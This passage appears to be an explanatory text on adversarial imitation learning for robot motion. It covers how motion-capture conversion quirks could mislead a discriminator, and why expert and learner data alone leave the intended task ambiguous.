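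Policies could still learn most of the movements, but the faults made some policies less reliable and some movements much harder to learn. These policies followed each recording directly, with no discriminator, so the study shows only that reference data contain differences a discriminator could use. Żołna and colleagues similarly warn that, with motion capture, a discriminator could mistake the mismatch between the data and the simulated body for expert behaviour.

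A researcher could test whether a trained discriminator relies on conversion quirks by giving it several conversions of the same human recording. The person's movement would be the same in each, so a large change in the logit would have to come from the conversion. If there were such a change, cleaner conversions would be a more direct remedy than regularisation. Policies trained on data from Araújo and colleagues' own conversion method had success rates close to those of policies trained on Unitree's dataset.

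### Two datasets can't identify the task

Suppose every demonstration shows an expert lifting a block under a bright light, while the learner works in the dark and leaves the block on the table. One designer wants the block lifted, and another wants the light on. A method that uses only the expert and learner data will produce the same reward function for both designers, because the data contain no information about which difference each designer cares about.

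Adding a different kind of recording can help, such as an episode in which somebody fails to lift the block under the bright light. If someone labels that episode as a failure, brightness alone no longer distinguishes success from failure, as it still would with more recordings of the same kind.

Żołna and colleagues draw on research into causality to point out that choosing between explanations the data can't distinguish requires further assumptions. These assumptions can be partial. To use constraining sets, for example, the designer needs to know only which frames contain no lifting.
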